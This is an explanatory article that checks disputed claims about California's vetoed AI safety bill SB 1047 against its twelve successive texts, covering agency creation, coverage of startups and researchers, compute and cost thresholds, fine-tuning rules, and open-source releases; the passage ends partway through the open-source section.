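# Disputed and inaccurate claims about what California's SB 1047 would do

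## The bill, its successive texts and how to check a claim against them

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, and Senators Roth, Stern and Rubio later joined as coauthors. Its sponsors, which in Sacramento means backers from outside the Legislature, were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described the bill as requiring basic precautions from the handful of companies training extremely powerful models and imposing no new obligations on startups. Opponents later disputed both points.

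The final wording is the "enrolled" text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor: the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It applied to a "covered model", roughly one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and more than $100 million of computing to train. Its aim was to prevent "critical harm", the bill's term for mass casualties, very costly damage by certain routes, and other harms of comparable gravity. A developer of such a model had to:

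- before training, secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, publishing a redacted copy;
- before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, take reasonable care over safeguards, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained;
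- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state Attorney General a signed annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could sue over violations. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their biggest customers were, and directed the state to start planning a public cloud called CalCompute.

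The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day. Tech Policy Press, which tracks such bills, gives the Assembly vote as 48–16, but a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the vote, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives it as 49–15. Even simple facts about SB 1047 are therefore worth checking in a second source. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models by size and cost and gave too little weight to where and how people used them. On 29 September 2025, he signed a different bill on frontier AI, SB 53.

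Because the governor vetoed SB 1047, no court ever interpreted it and no official ever applied it. Arguments about what it would have done can therefore rest only on the bill's text, which changed repeatedly, and on predictions about how people would have acted under it.

### How a California bill changes

A bill's author can amend it while a committee holds it, a committee can require amendments before passing it, and members can amend it again on the floor. SB 1047 was amended in all three ways. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, records "author's amendments" on 5 June, after which the bill went back to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee set out the changes it wanted in an analysis dated 18 June, and a new text followed on 20 June. Members last amended the bill on the Assembly floor on 22 August. The state constitution requires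 the Legislature to publish a bill's final form online for at least 72 hours before a vote, so the text that members approved on 28 August had been public for some days.

A committee's amendments change a bill only after the full house adopts them at the bill's "second reading", and the new text appears in print only after that. On Thursday 15 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with major amendments, which Wiener announced that day. The amended text is dated Monday 19 August. The delay was routine. LegiPlex, another legislative tracker, shows that a different bill on the same calendar left committee on 15 August with the note "Do pass as amended", and that the Assembly amended it at second reading on 19 August.

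Secondary sources tend not to distinguish the announcement of the August changes from their publication four days later. Tech Policy Press dates the changes to the 15th, the day they were announced, but on the 16th the only text in print was still that of 3 July. A critic who attacked the 3 July wording that day had the current text right but may still have left readers with a poor idea of how the bill would change, since its author had already promised to amend it.

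California's official legislative information site shows words added to a bill in blue italics and deleted words in red strikethrough. It marks only the changes from the immediately preceding version, so a phrase that Wiener deleted in April does not appear on the July page. A separate tab compares versions that are further apart.

Copies elsewhere on the web often lose the formatting, so deleted and current wording run together. One copy of the California Legislature's version of 16 April gives the title as the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act". The bill never had that name; the amendments made that day replaced "Systems" with "Models". A document that discusses the "Systems Act" is therefore probably based on a text from before mid-April. A plain copy of the California Legislature's 3 July version contains two consecutive enforcement sections, the first of which is the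 deleted wording of 20 June. Someone who searched that page for "deletion" could find a deleted clause and quote it in good faith.

Each version also opens with a "digest", a summary by the Legislature's lawyers. The digest helps readers navigate the bill but has no legal force. The operative text begins after the words "do enact as follows".

### The twelve versions

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions: the bill as introduced, ten amended texts and the enrolled one. Under the 7 February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. On 16 April, the "limited duty exemption"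 replaced the determination. It served much the same purpose until the June committee amendments abolished it.

The coverage column gives the test that would apply to newly trained models before 2027. Later texts added separate rules for fine-tuned models. The shutdown column shows whether each text included the shutdown duty, and what the duty covered in the February, July and final texts.

| Version (2024) | Coverage test | Standard of care | Certification | Enforcement and oversight | Shutdown rule |
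| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 February, introduced | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | "Reasonably exclude" danger to be exempt; otherwise reasonable assurance | Positive safety determination under penalty of perjury; annual certification if not exempt | Attorney General; Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Required unless exempt; all copies and derivatives on machines a person holds |
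| 20 March | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | As February | Positive safety determination, or annual certification | Attorney General; Division | Required unless exempt |
| 8 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | As February | Positive safety determination, or annual certification | Attorney General; Division | Required unless exempt |
| 16 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | As February | Limited duty exemption, or annual certification | Attorney General; Division | Required unless exempt |
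| 30 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | As February | Limited duty exemption, or annual certification | Attorney General; Division | Required unless exempt |
| 16 May | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | As February | Limited duty exemption, or annual certification | Attorney General; Division | Required unless exempt |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Reasonable assurance | Limited duty exemption, or annual certification | Attorney General; Division | Required unless exempt |
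| 20 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Reasonable assurance | Annual certification under penalty of perjury; no exemption | Attorney General; Division under a new Board of Frontier Models | Required |
| 3 July | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Reasonable assurance | Annual certification under penalty of perjury | Attorney General, and Labor Commissioner on whistleblowing; Division under five-member Board | Required; derivatives only if the developer controls them |
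| 19 August | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Reasonable care | Signed statement to the Attorney General; no perjury clause | Attorney General; Government Operations Agency with nine-member Board | Required |
| 22 August | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Reasonable care | Signed statement to the Attorney General | As 19 August | Required; model and derivatives only if the developer controls them |
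| 3 September, enrolled | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Reasonable care | Signed statement to the Attorney General | As 19 August | As 22 August |

Most of the changes to the bill were made on three dates. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that on 5 June Wiener added the $100 million cost test, dropped the clause that covered models of similar performance, and changed the "reasonably exclude" standard. The 20 June amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model owed the full set of duties. The 19 August amendments removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* sets the 22 August text beside the enrolled one. The two are nearly identical, so for most purposes a claim about the bill as passed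 can be checked against either.

Not all the amendments favoured developers. The June change removed a way out for them, and *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, regrets the change in a later note as a drawback with no gain in safety. So "they watered it down" is not a reliable guide to what any given version contained.

### Checking a claim

The method has four steps.

1. Date the claim. What counts is the day on which someone made it, which may be months before the day someone else repeated it. Open letters and web pages also get edited. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes the exemption as a live part of the bill and flags its removal in brackets; many pages carry no such flag.
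2. Find the version then in force, meaning the latest one in print on that date. If the author had already announced further amendments, note that as well.
3. Read the operative clause together with its definitions.
4. Compare the clause with later versions, to see whether the claim was still true by the time the Legislature voted.

People most often skip the third step, and the shutdown rule shows how that can mislead them. The 3 July version and the enrolled text both required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Someone who compared only those clauses would miss a change in the definition of "full shutdown". In July it covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model" without qualification, and derivatives that the developer controlled. By 22 August it covered the model itself only where a developer controlled it. That change matters a lot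 to a company that has published a model for anyone to download, because the company no longer controls the copies.

A disputed claim then gets one of four verdicts.

- *False of every version.* Nothing in the bill from February to September supports it, on any reading that the definitions allow.
- *True only of an earlier version.* Superseded text supports the claim, and a later amendment removed that text. The date matters a great deal here. A sentence written in May may have been accurate when its author wrote it, while the same sentence in September was simply out of date.
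- *A defensible reading.* The wording was unclear enough that a careful reader could arrive at the claim, even if some other reading is better.
- *A forecast.* The claim concerns what companies, judges or officials would have done. The text can make a forecast more or less plausible, but it can't settle the matter.

Many statements need more than one verdict, because a single sentence may combine a fact about a clause with a prediction about its effects. None of the four verdicts is a judgment of anyone's honesty, since people misread long bills and the text of this one kept changing.

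### A worked case: did the bill create a new state agency for AI?

Versions of this claim appeared in law-firm notes, news reports and policy trackers throughout 2024. It is good for practice because few people feel strongly about it and the answer depends on the date.

The February text created a new Frontier Model Division inside the existing Department of Technology. The Division would review developers' certifications and publish summaries of them, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, issue safety standards, accredit outside certifiers, publish anonymized incident reports, advise on when an AI incident might amount to a state of emergency, and charge fees to cover its costs. A developer without an exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", which included any applicable guidance the Division issued. But the Division could not sue anyone or impose a fine, since those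 steps required the Attorney General and a court, and no clause required developers to get its approval before training a model.

Whether the division was a "state agency" depends on what the word means. In California government, "Agency" usually names one of the large groupings at the top of the executive branch, several levels above a division within a department. In ordinary English, an office with its own staff, fees and rule-writing duties is an agency, and Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, used the word that way in a July note. A person who said between February and mid-August that SB 1047 would create a new state agency for AI was therefore describing a real provision in slightly loose language.

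By June the Division sat in the Government Operations Agency, and the committee amendments put it under a new Board of Frontier Models, which had five members in the 3 July text. By then developers only had to "consider" the Division's guidance, whereas in the February text non-exempt developers had to implement it. The Division had also gained one significant power, to update by regulation, from 2027, the definition of which models the bill covered. Such details can help identify which text a description is based on. For example, Foley & Lardner's list of the Division's powers includes setting up accreditation. A clause on accrediting auditors was in the 20 June text but not the 3 July one, so checking a July document against the right text requires knowing the day it was written.

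Amendments in August removed the Division from the bill. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's sponsors, says stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The amendments gave the existing Government Operations Agency what the sponsors considered the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. Developers would now send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported the removal on 19 August, the date of the new text.

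The Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five members to nine. Under the enrolled text, the governor would appoint five of them, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members. The Board had a much narrower range of duties than the Division, but no regulation or guidance under that part of the bill could take effect without its approval. The conflict-of-interest rule even refers to companies "subject to regulation by the board".

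That leaves the claim with different verdicts depending on who made it, and when.

Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a policy tracker entry on the Assembly vote of 28 August, states that the bill adopted that day required a Frontier Model Division under the Department of Technology. This is true only of an earlier version. Amendments had removed the Division from the bill nine days before the vote, and it had left the Department of Technology about two months before that. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* correctly reported on 29 August that the Division was gone and that a board would sit within the existing agency.

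A weaker form of the claim, that the bill as passed would create a new state body with a say over AI rules, remained true after the August amendments. The Board was new, and the rules needed its approval. Calling it an "agency" is a stretch, because it sat within an agency that drafted the rules, but the reading is defensible. Supporters who replied that the amendments had eliminated the new regulator were right about the Division but overlooked the Board.

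Pillsbury (2024), another law firm, wrote while the bill was on the governor's desk that it would "establish a Government Operations Agency, a consortium" to plan the public cloud. No version of the bill would have created that agency, which already existed and is mentioned in the February digest's description of existing law. The mistake almost certainly comes from the digest of the final text, which says the bill would "establish in the Government Operations Agency a consortium". Without the word "in", the phrase appears to mean that the bill creates the agency. The operative section on CalCompute has the same awkward word order, but the section before it places the Board in that agency and requires the agency to write regulations, which would make little sense if the agency were a cloud-computing consortium.

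The worry about overhead was a forecast. The February and July texts state what the Division could do and limit its fees to its reasonable costs, but they can't show how many people it would have hired, how quickly it would have worked, or whether developers would have found it a burden.

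## Whether small startups and academic researchers were covered

When Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office said it would put no new obligations on startups. Throughout the summer of 2024, investors and trade groups told founders that it would, and some said university researchers were at risk too. Many of their statements mixed a claim about the bill's text, that it would regulate small developers, with a prediction that regulating large developers would hurt small ones.

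In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (19 June 2024), Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that the computing threshold would soon cover many models besides the largest ones, and that this "would really hurt startups and burden small developers". Midha added that no rational founder or academic researcher would risk jail or financial ruin to advance the field.

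Two days later Y Combinator, a startup incubator, released a letter, signed by more than 140 founders, opposing the bill. *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) quotes Y Combinator's head of public policy calling the letter "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". That summer the newsletter From the New World wrote that the bill would "intentionally destroy" the startup ecosystem. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated page from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says the bill discriminates against "AI startup developers". The page quotes wording that was in print only from 5 to 20 June, so it probably relies on the 5 June text.

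By 15 July, the bill's critics included the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and opponents said it could stifle small startups (Fortune, 2024). The National Venture Capital Association wrote in August to oppose the bill.

On 1 July, Wiener wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that "startups aren't covered by the bill". But coverage depended on how much computing a developer used and, from June, on what that computing cost. No version used the word "startup" in its coverage test or exempted anyone for being young, small or short of revenue.

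### The similar-performance clause

Until 5 June, the bill covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing that one would reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to a model trained above that threshold in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks for general ability. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set no minimum cost for either condition.

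JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' notes, reported that the February text applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the words "in 2024" had been left in this first test by mistake, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. The 8 April amendments removed them from that test but kept them in the performance test, where they fixed the standard at what a very big training run could achieve in 2024.

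This gave startups good reason to worry at first. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given performance halved every year, a run that cost $130 million in 2024 would cost about $4 million in 2029, even if chips got no cheaper. The resulting model would still match the 2024 standard, so a small company could have come under the bill without approaching 10^26 operations. A real example of the trend came in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. V3 scored close to that year's leading models on many benchmarks.

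The standard was also hard to apply. Wiener wrote in his July letter that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, so a founder would have had to compare a planned model with one that nobody had released.

The positive safety determination might have helped startups. Under the April text, a developer could make one for a model that was no more capable than another model with such a determination, provided it also scored lower on the relevant benchmarks. A startup building a model in 2029 that was only as capable as those of 2024 could probably have relied on a bigger company's finding. But it would still have had to certify the basis for its determination to the state under penalty of perjury, a real burden for a company with no legal department.

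Wiener wrote in his letter that several amendments had already been made to avoid unintentionally covering startups. Midha made the efficiency argument two weeks after the 5 June text dropped the performance test, so it was true only of an earlier version. Under the new text, a more efficient model was less likely to be covered because it used fewer operations and cost less.

Y Combinator's letter, as quoted by Wiener, also claimed more broadly that courts could easily apply the bill to "even pedestrian software" and that a frontier designation might plausibly reach Google's search algorithm. This was false of every version of the bill. Its definition of artificial intelligence was very wide, which might well have worried someone who read no further, but its duties applied only to covered models, and ordinary software fell far short of both the computing test and the performance test.

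The a16z interviewer made a similar slip, telling Midha that Apple's Macintosh G4 had enough computing power to fall under the bill. The interviewer had described 10^26 as a number of operations per second, but the bill used it as a total for a whole training run. A G4 could do a few billion operations a second at best, so it would have needed about a billion years to reach that total.

### What 10^26 operations cost

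How the computing test and the $100 million cost test fitted together from June onwards depends on the speed and price of chips.

Take Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, and assume that it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Meta reported speeds of about that level when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. The sum then runs:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
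- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

The price of $2 an hour is also an assumption, though DeepSeek used the same price for a closely related chip. With 10,000 chips, the run would take more than nine months.

At half the price, the same run costs about $69 million and falls outside the bill. The run reaches the bill's $100 million threshold at $1.44 an hour. Below that price, a developer has to use more than 10^26 operations to reach the threshold.

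| Price per chip-hour | Cost of a run just over 10^26 operations | Covered? | Size a run must exceed to be covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3.00 | $208 million | Yes | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | Yes | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | No | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | No | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. Less precise arithmetic does too, because it lets a chip do more operations in an hour and the bill counted every operation equally, whatever its precision.

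The $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation each year from 2026. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, wrote to Wiener on 6 August that the thresholds gave startups little protection because computing costs "will go down over time". This is backwards for a training run of any fixed size, because falling costs would have taken runs below the $100 million threshold and out of the bill's scope. Engine's stronger point, about regulators changing the thresholds, is discussed below.

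Midha objected to the dollar test for a different reason. He said it was impossible to tell whether it counted data purchases, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. The 5 June text partly answered this. It counted only "computing power", at average cloud prices as the developer reasonably assessed them, which excluded data purchases and salaries. It was less clear about failed or preliminary runs, and a lawyer could have argued either way. The question about base models was a fair one in June.

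Because the bill valued computing at market rates, a developer could have passed the $100 million mark without spending $100 million, a point neither side made much of. A startup training on free credits from a cloud company, or a university using donated machines, would have had to count that computing at the going rate.

Few startups could have paid for a covered training run. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) counts more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. That would not have paid for one such run, and a few very large fundraisers pull the average up, so the typical startup had raised far less.

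### Fine-tuning, and a startup with $2 million

Most AI startups do not train large models from scratch. They adapt an existing model, often by fine-tuning it on their own data. For them, the important distinction was between a modified copy of somebody else's covered model and a new covered model of their own.

The April text counted any modified copy of a model as a "derivative model", however much work had gone into it, and applied most duties only to models that were not derivatives. Its definition of a developer excluded anyone who merely built applications on "sourced models". The text was less clear about a startup that owned a fine-tuned copy, because the definition included anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. The Legislature's summary of that text described incident reporting as a duty of "a developer", without the limit to non-derivative models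 that appeared in the June summary. A cautious founder could have concluded in April that the duty to report safety incidents applied to fine-tuned copies too.

On 5 June Wiener added a proportional rule. In the California Legislature's text of that date, a model stopped being a derivative if it was fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computing used to train the original. MultiState quotes an explanation that below that threshold the original developer did most of the work and so still bears the consequences. The text did not specify who was responsible above it. If the original training counted towards the fine-tuner's 10^26 operations and $100 million, the result was a covered model, but if only the fine-tuner's own computing counted, there might have been no responsible developer. Midha raised the same question about base models.

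The June committee amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed number. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would become the developer of a new covered model. That much computing costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, but the rule set no minimum dollar cost for fine-tuning, and neither did the California Legislature's 3 July text. Wiener wrote on 1 July that only models costing over $100 million were covered. This was true of the original model, but a fine-tuned version could be covered even if the fine-tuning cost less. Wiener mentioned the fine-tuning rule elsewhere in the same letter.

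The August amendments added a minimum cost for fine-tuning. Under the enrolled text, the California Legislature's final version, fine-tuning produced a covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing.

A startup that spends $2 million on computing to adapt a covered model, at $2 per chip-hour, gets a million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly 5% of the fine-tuning threshold for operations and 20% of the threshold for spending.

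| Text | Where fine-tuning made a new model | The $2 million project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 April | Nowhere; every modified copy was a derivative | A derivative, free of most duties; incident reporting unclear |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original computing | A derivative, at no more than about 1.4% |
| 20 June and 3 July | From 3 × 10^25 operations | Not a new covered model, but a regulator could lower the figure from 2027 |
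| Enrolled | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if also over $10 million | Not a new covered model, and no regulation could make it one |

So the startup would not have owed the main duties under any of these texts, and under the final version it fell well outside them. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the amended bill covers a developer only if it spends $100 million on computing to train a model, spends $10 million to fine-tune a model that expensive, or rents out a very large computing cluster.

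The final text contained one drafting error that concerns this startup. The definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $2 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, unless it qualified as a derivative in another way, such as by being combined with other software. The drafters almost certainly meant cheap fine-tunes to count as derivatives. The startup had no duties under the bill on either reading. The difference mattered more to the original developer, whose safeguards had to take derivatives into account.

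The bill's lighter treatment of derivative models favoured companies with little money. A few startups do train frontier models, but a company with little money is much more likely to adapt an existing model than to spend over $100 million building one. Chamber of Progress mistakenly argued that the bill favoured large companies. It objected that original "frontier models", which it described as the tools of startups and new entrants, were treated more harshly than derivative models, which it described as the choice of large companies.

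### Whether a state agency could have lowered the thresholds

Regulators could revise the definition of a covered model from 2027, so opponents feared that a law aimed at the largest companies in 2024 would cover much smaller ones by 2030. Engine thought regulators might raise the thresholds to keep up with the newest models or lower them because "more can be done with less", and compared lowering them to the spread of the federal income tax.

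The power to adjust the bill's thresholds covered the computing used for initial training and for fine-tuning, but never the $100 million floor. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the amendments that created the power, states that only future legislation could change the dollar figure.

That limit greatly weakened the power. If the agency had cut the training threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure the European Union uses, training runs costing less than $100 million would still have been exempt. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the agency could have lowered the effective threshold by a little over a quarter at that price, and not at all at $1 per chip-hour.

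Engine's claim about fine-tuning was better supported than its critics allowed. When it wrote on 6 August, the 3 July text was the current version of the bill, and it let the Frontier Model Division reset the fine-tuning threshold with no minimum dollar amount. The committee's own analysis also included an obvious argument for a lower threshold. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning almost a third as large as the original run.

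A Division that took this argument seriously might have lowered the threshold substantially, and fine-tuners using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations would then have become developers with full duties. It would have needed evidence, because the amendments required any update to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and to apply to models posing the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. Still, the fear was a defensible reading of the July text.

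The August amendments removed this possibility. Under the enrolled text, the Government Operations Agency took over the power and would have had to consider federal thresholds and comments from academics, industry and the open-source community. It could not change the $10 million threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so the agency could have lowered the effective fine-tuning threshold no further than about a quarter of its starting value. The $2 million startup would not have been covered whatever the agency did. If the agency had issued no regulation, the original thresholds would have remained.

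A later legislature could also have lowered the dollar thresholds, as it can with any threshold in a statute, but the claim that it would have done so is a prediction about politics.

### University researchers

Claims about academics were usually vaguer than those about startups. Midha said that academics, like founders, would struggle to define training costs and might face jail. The AI Alliance, whose members include university laboratories, published a statement against the bill, and Chamber of Progress quotes its warning that the bill would "lower access to the field's cutting edge". This warning is about what researchers could obtain, so it could be true even if the bill did not regulate them.

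The same thresholds applied to universities and companies. A professor who studied a covered model, tested its safeguards or fine-tuned it on a research budget would not have become a developer under the bill. A laboratory would have become one only if it used more than $100 million of computing for one training run, or more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model.

Public universities probably had a second protection. The final text defined a developer as a "person", and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". The natural reading is that everything on the list is nongovernmental, which would exclude the University of California and the national laboratories. But the list also includes corporations, and the university's governing board is legally a corporation, so the university was arguably covered. Private universities such as Stanford could rely only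 on the thresholds.

Other parts of the bill were meant to help these researchers. CalCompute, a planned public cloud, would expand access to computing and be housed within the University of California if possible, but only if the Legislature funded it. Whistleblower protection covered unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm from covered models, including some academics. The Legislature's findings also named access to computing for "academic researchers and startups" as a state responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill was intended to destroy the startup ecosystem, and nothing in any version supported that claim.

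### Small companies with duties of their own

The statement that startups had no obligations at all was slightly too strong. The final text put some duties on companies that trained nothing.

Under SB 1047, a covered developer's contractors and subcontractors could not have stopped their employees from reporting certain safety concerns to the state, or retaliated against them for doing so. That rule would have covered a ten-person company that tested models for a large laboratory. A small auditing firm that checked a covered developer's compliance would have faced audit rules and possible fines. The customer checks for computing clusters would have applied only to those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is around 100,000 H100 chips at their usual peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second each, so small cloud companies would not have been covered.

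The sponsors' page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that the vast majority of AI startups would have "little or no" new duties, a more careful claim than the one in Wiener's letter.

### Effects on companies outside the bill

Engine accepted that the bill would directly cover very few developers in 2024, but argued that startups depend on those few. Startups build on models that larger companies release, and they benefit when several companies compete on price and quality. If the bill discouraged some companies from developing models, startups would have fewer to choose from and might pay more. Engine worried most that companies would stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

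The reasoning is sound, but nobody knows how large the effect would have been. Covered developers would have had compliance costs and might have passed them on. However, they were already spending more than $100 million on computing for a single model, and the Assembly committee argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures the companies claimed to follow already. If they did follow them, the extra cost would have been mostly for audits, paperwork and legal risk.

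The bill's text also affected startups as customers of larger developers. The April version required covered developers to place "reasonable requirements" on those who built derivative models, so a startup might have faced extra conditions in its licence. The final text dropped that provision. It also voided contract terms that tried to shift a developer's liability under the bill onto someone else in exchange for access to its products, so a large laboratory could not simply have passed that liability to startups that used its models.

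Startups also lost a protection when the final text dropped the pricing rules in the bill that the Assembly committee considered in June. Those rules required sellers of access to covered models to publish uniform prices, barred unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in pricing, and allowed cheaper access for academic institutions.

Startups whose products ran on a covered model would also have gone offline if the developer shut that model down. The final text would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting down a model, but it did not mention customers' businesses. Startups already faced much of this risk, since a company that hosts a model can usually withdraw it.

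Investors' caution is the hardest effect to assess. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill predicted a "chilling effect" on AI investment and on small businesses. Nothing in the bill's text gave investors a reason to avoid a company that planned to spend $2 million on fine-tuning. They did have a reason to hesitate if they hoped the same company would one day train a $200 million model, and venture capital is largely a bet on that sort of growth. Some investors might also have held back because they misunderstood who was covered, and the people warning them that the bill regulated startups would have been partly responsible.

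### Who would meet the test now

The available figures suggest that few recent models would have been covered. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 used roughly a tenth of that. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 operations. On the H100 assumptions used above, that much computing would cost nearly $700 million at $2 per chip-hour and almost $350 million at $1, so Grok 4 comfortably meets both tests.

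OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how much computing they use to train their leading models. Their largest runs in 2026 probably exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, but outsiders have to infer that. An efficient developer working at DeepSeek's 2024 scale would still fall outside the bill.

xAI is an awkward case for Wiener's assurance that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The company was about two years old when it released Grok 4. It was a startup by age and a large laboratory by spending, and SB 1047 looked only at spending. California's later law, SB 53, added a test of size. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which analysed that bill in 2025, its fullest duties fell on developers that used an extraordinarily high amount of computing and also had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that met only the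 computing test had to publish a simpler transparency report.

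## Whether open-source AI releases would have been banned

Startups, universities and hobbyists rely on open-weight models, and for much of 2024 critics warned that SB 1047 would cut off the supply. They made three different claims, often together. The strongest was that the bill prohibited developers from publishing a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine what it does. Another was that the bill required every covered model to have a "kill switch" that let its developer turn off copies on other people's computers. The mildest was that developers would remain free to publish weights but would stop because of the duties that came with publishing.

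Organised opponents mostly did not claim that the bill would ban open-source releases. In a June 2024 letter, which the International Center for Law and Economics (2024) and the R Street Institute both published, a coalition conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California, went a little further. In a letter to the Assembly Speaker on 19 August, they described the bill as restricting the open-sourcing of "sufficiently capable model derivatives" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

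The kill-switch claim appeared early and lasted all year. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued on 3 April that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and that this would impede open-sourcing. In May, the AI Alliance accepted that the bill did not target open source but said the shutdown rule would affect it "dramatically", as quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, brought the claim to a much wider audience in August.

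Many of the same people predicted that the bill would deter open-source releases. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors a personal submission on 29 April. Howard (2024) argues, in the words of its title, that *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. Lofgren and Eshoo expected the bill to push developers of highly capable systems towards keeping them closed.

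### The rule on releasing a model

No version of the bill prohibited publishing weights as such. The enrolled text barred developers from making a covered model available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same rule applied to a chatbot available only through a website.

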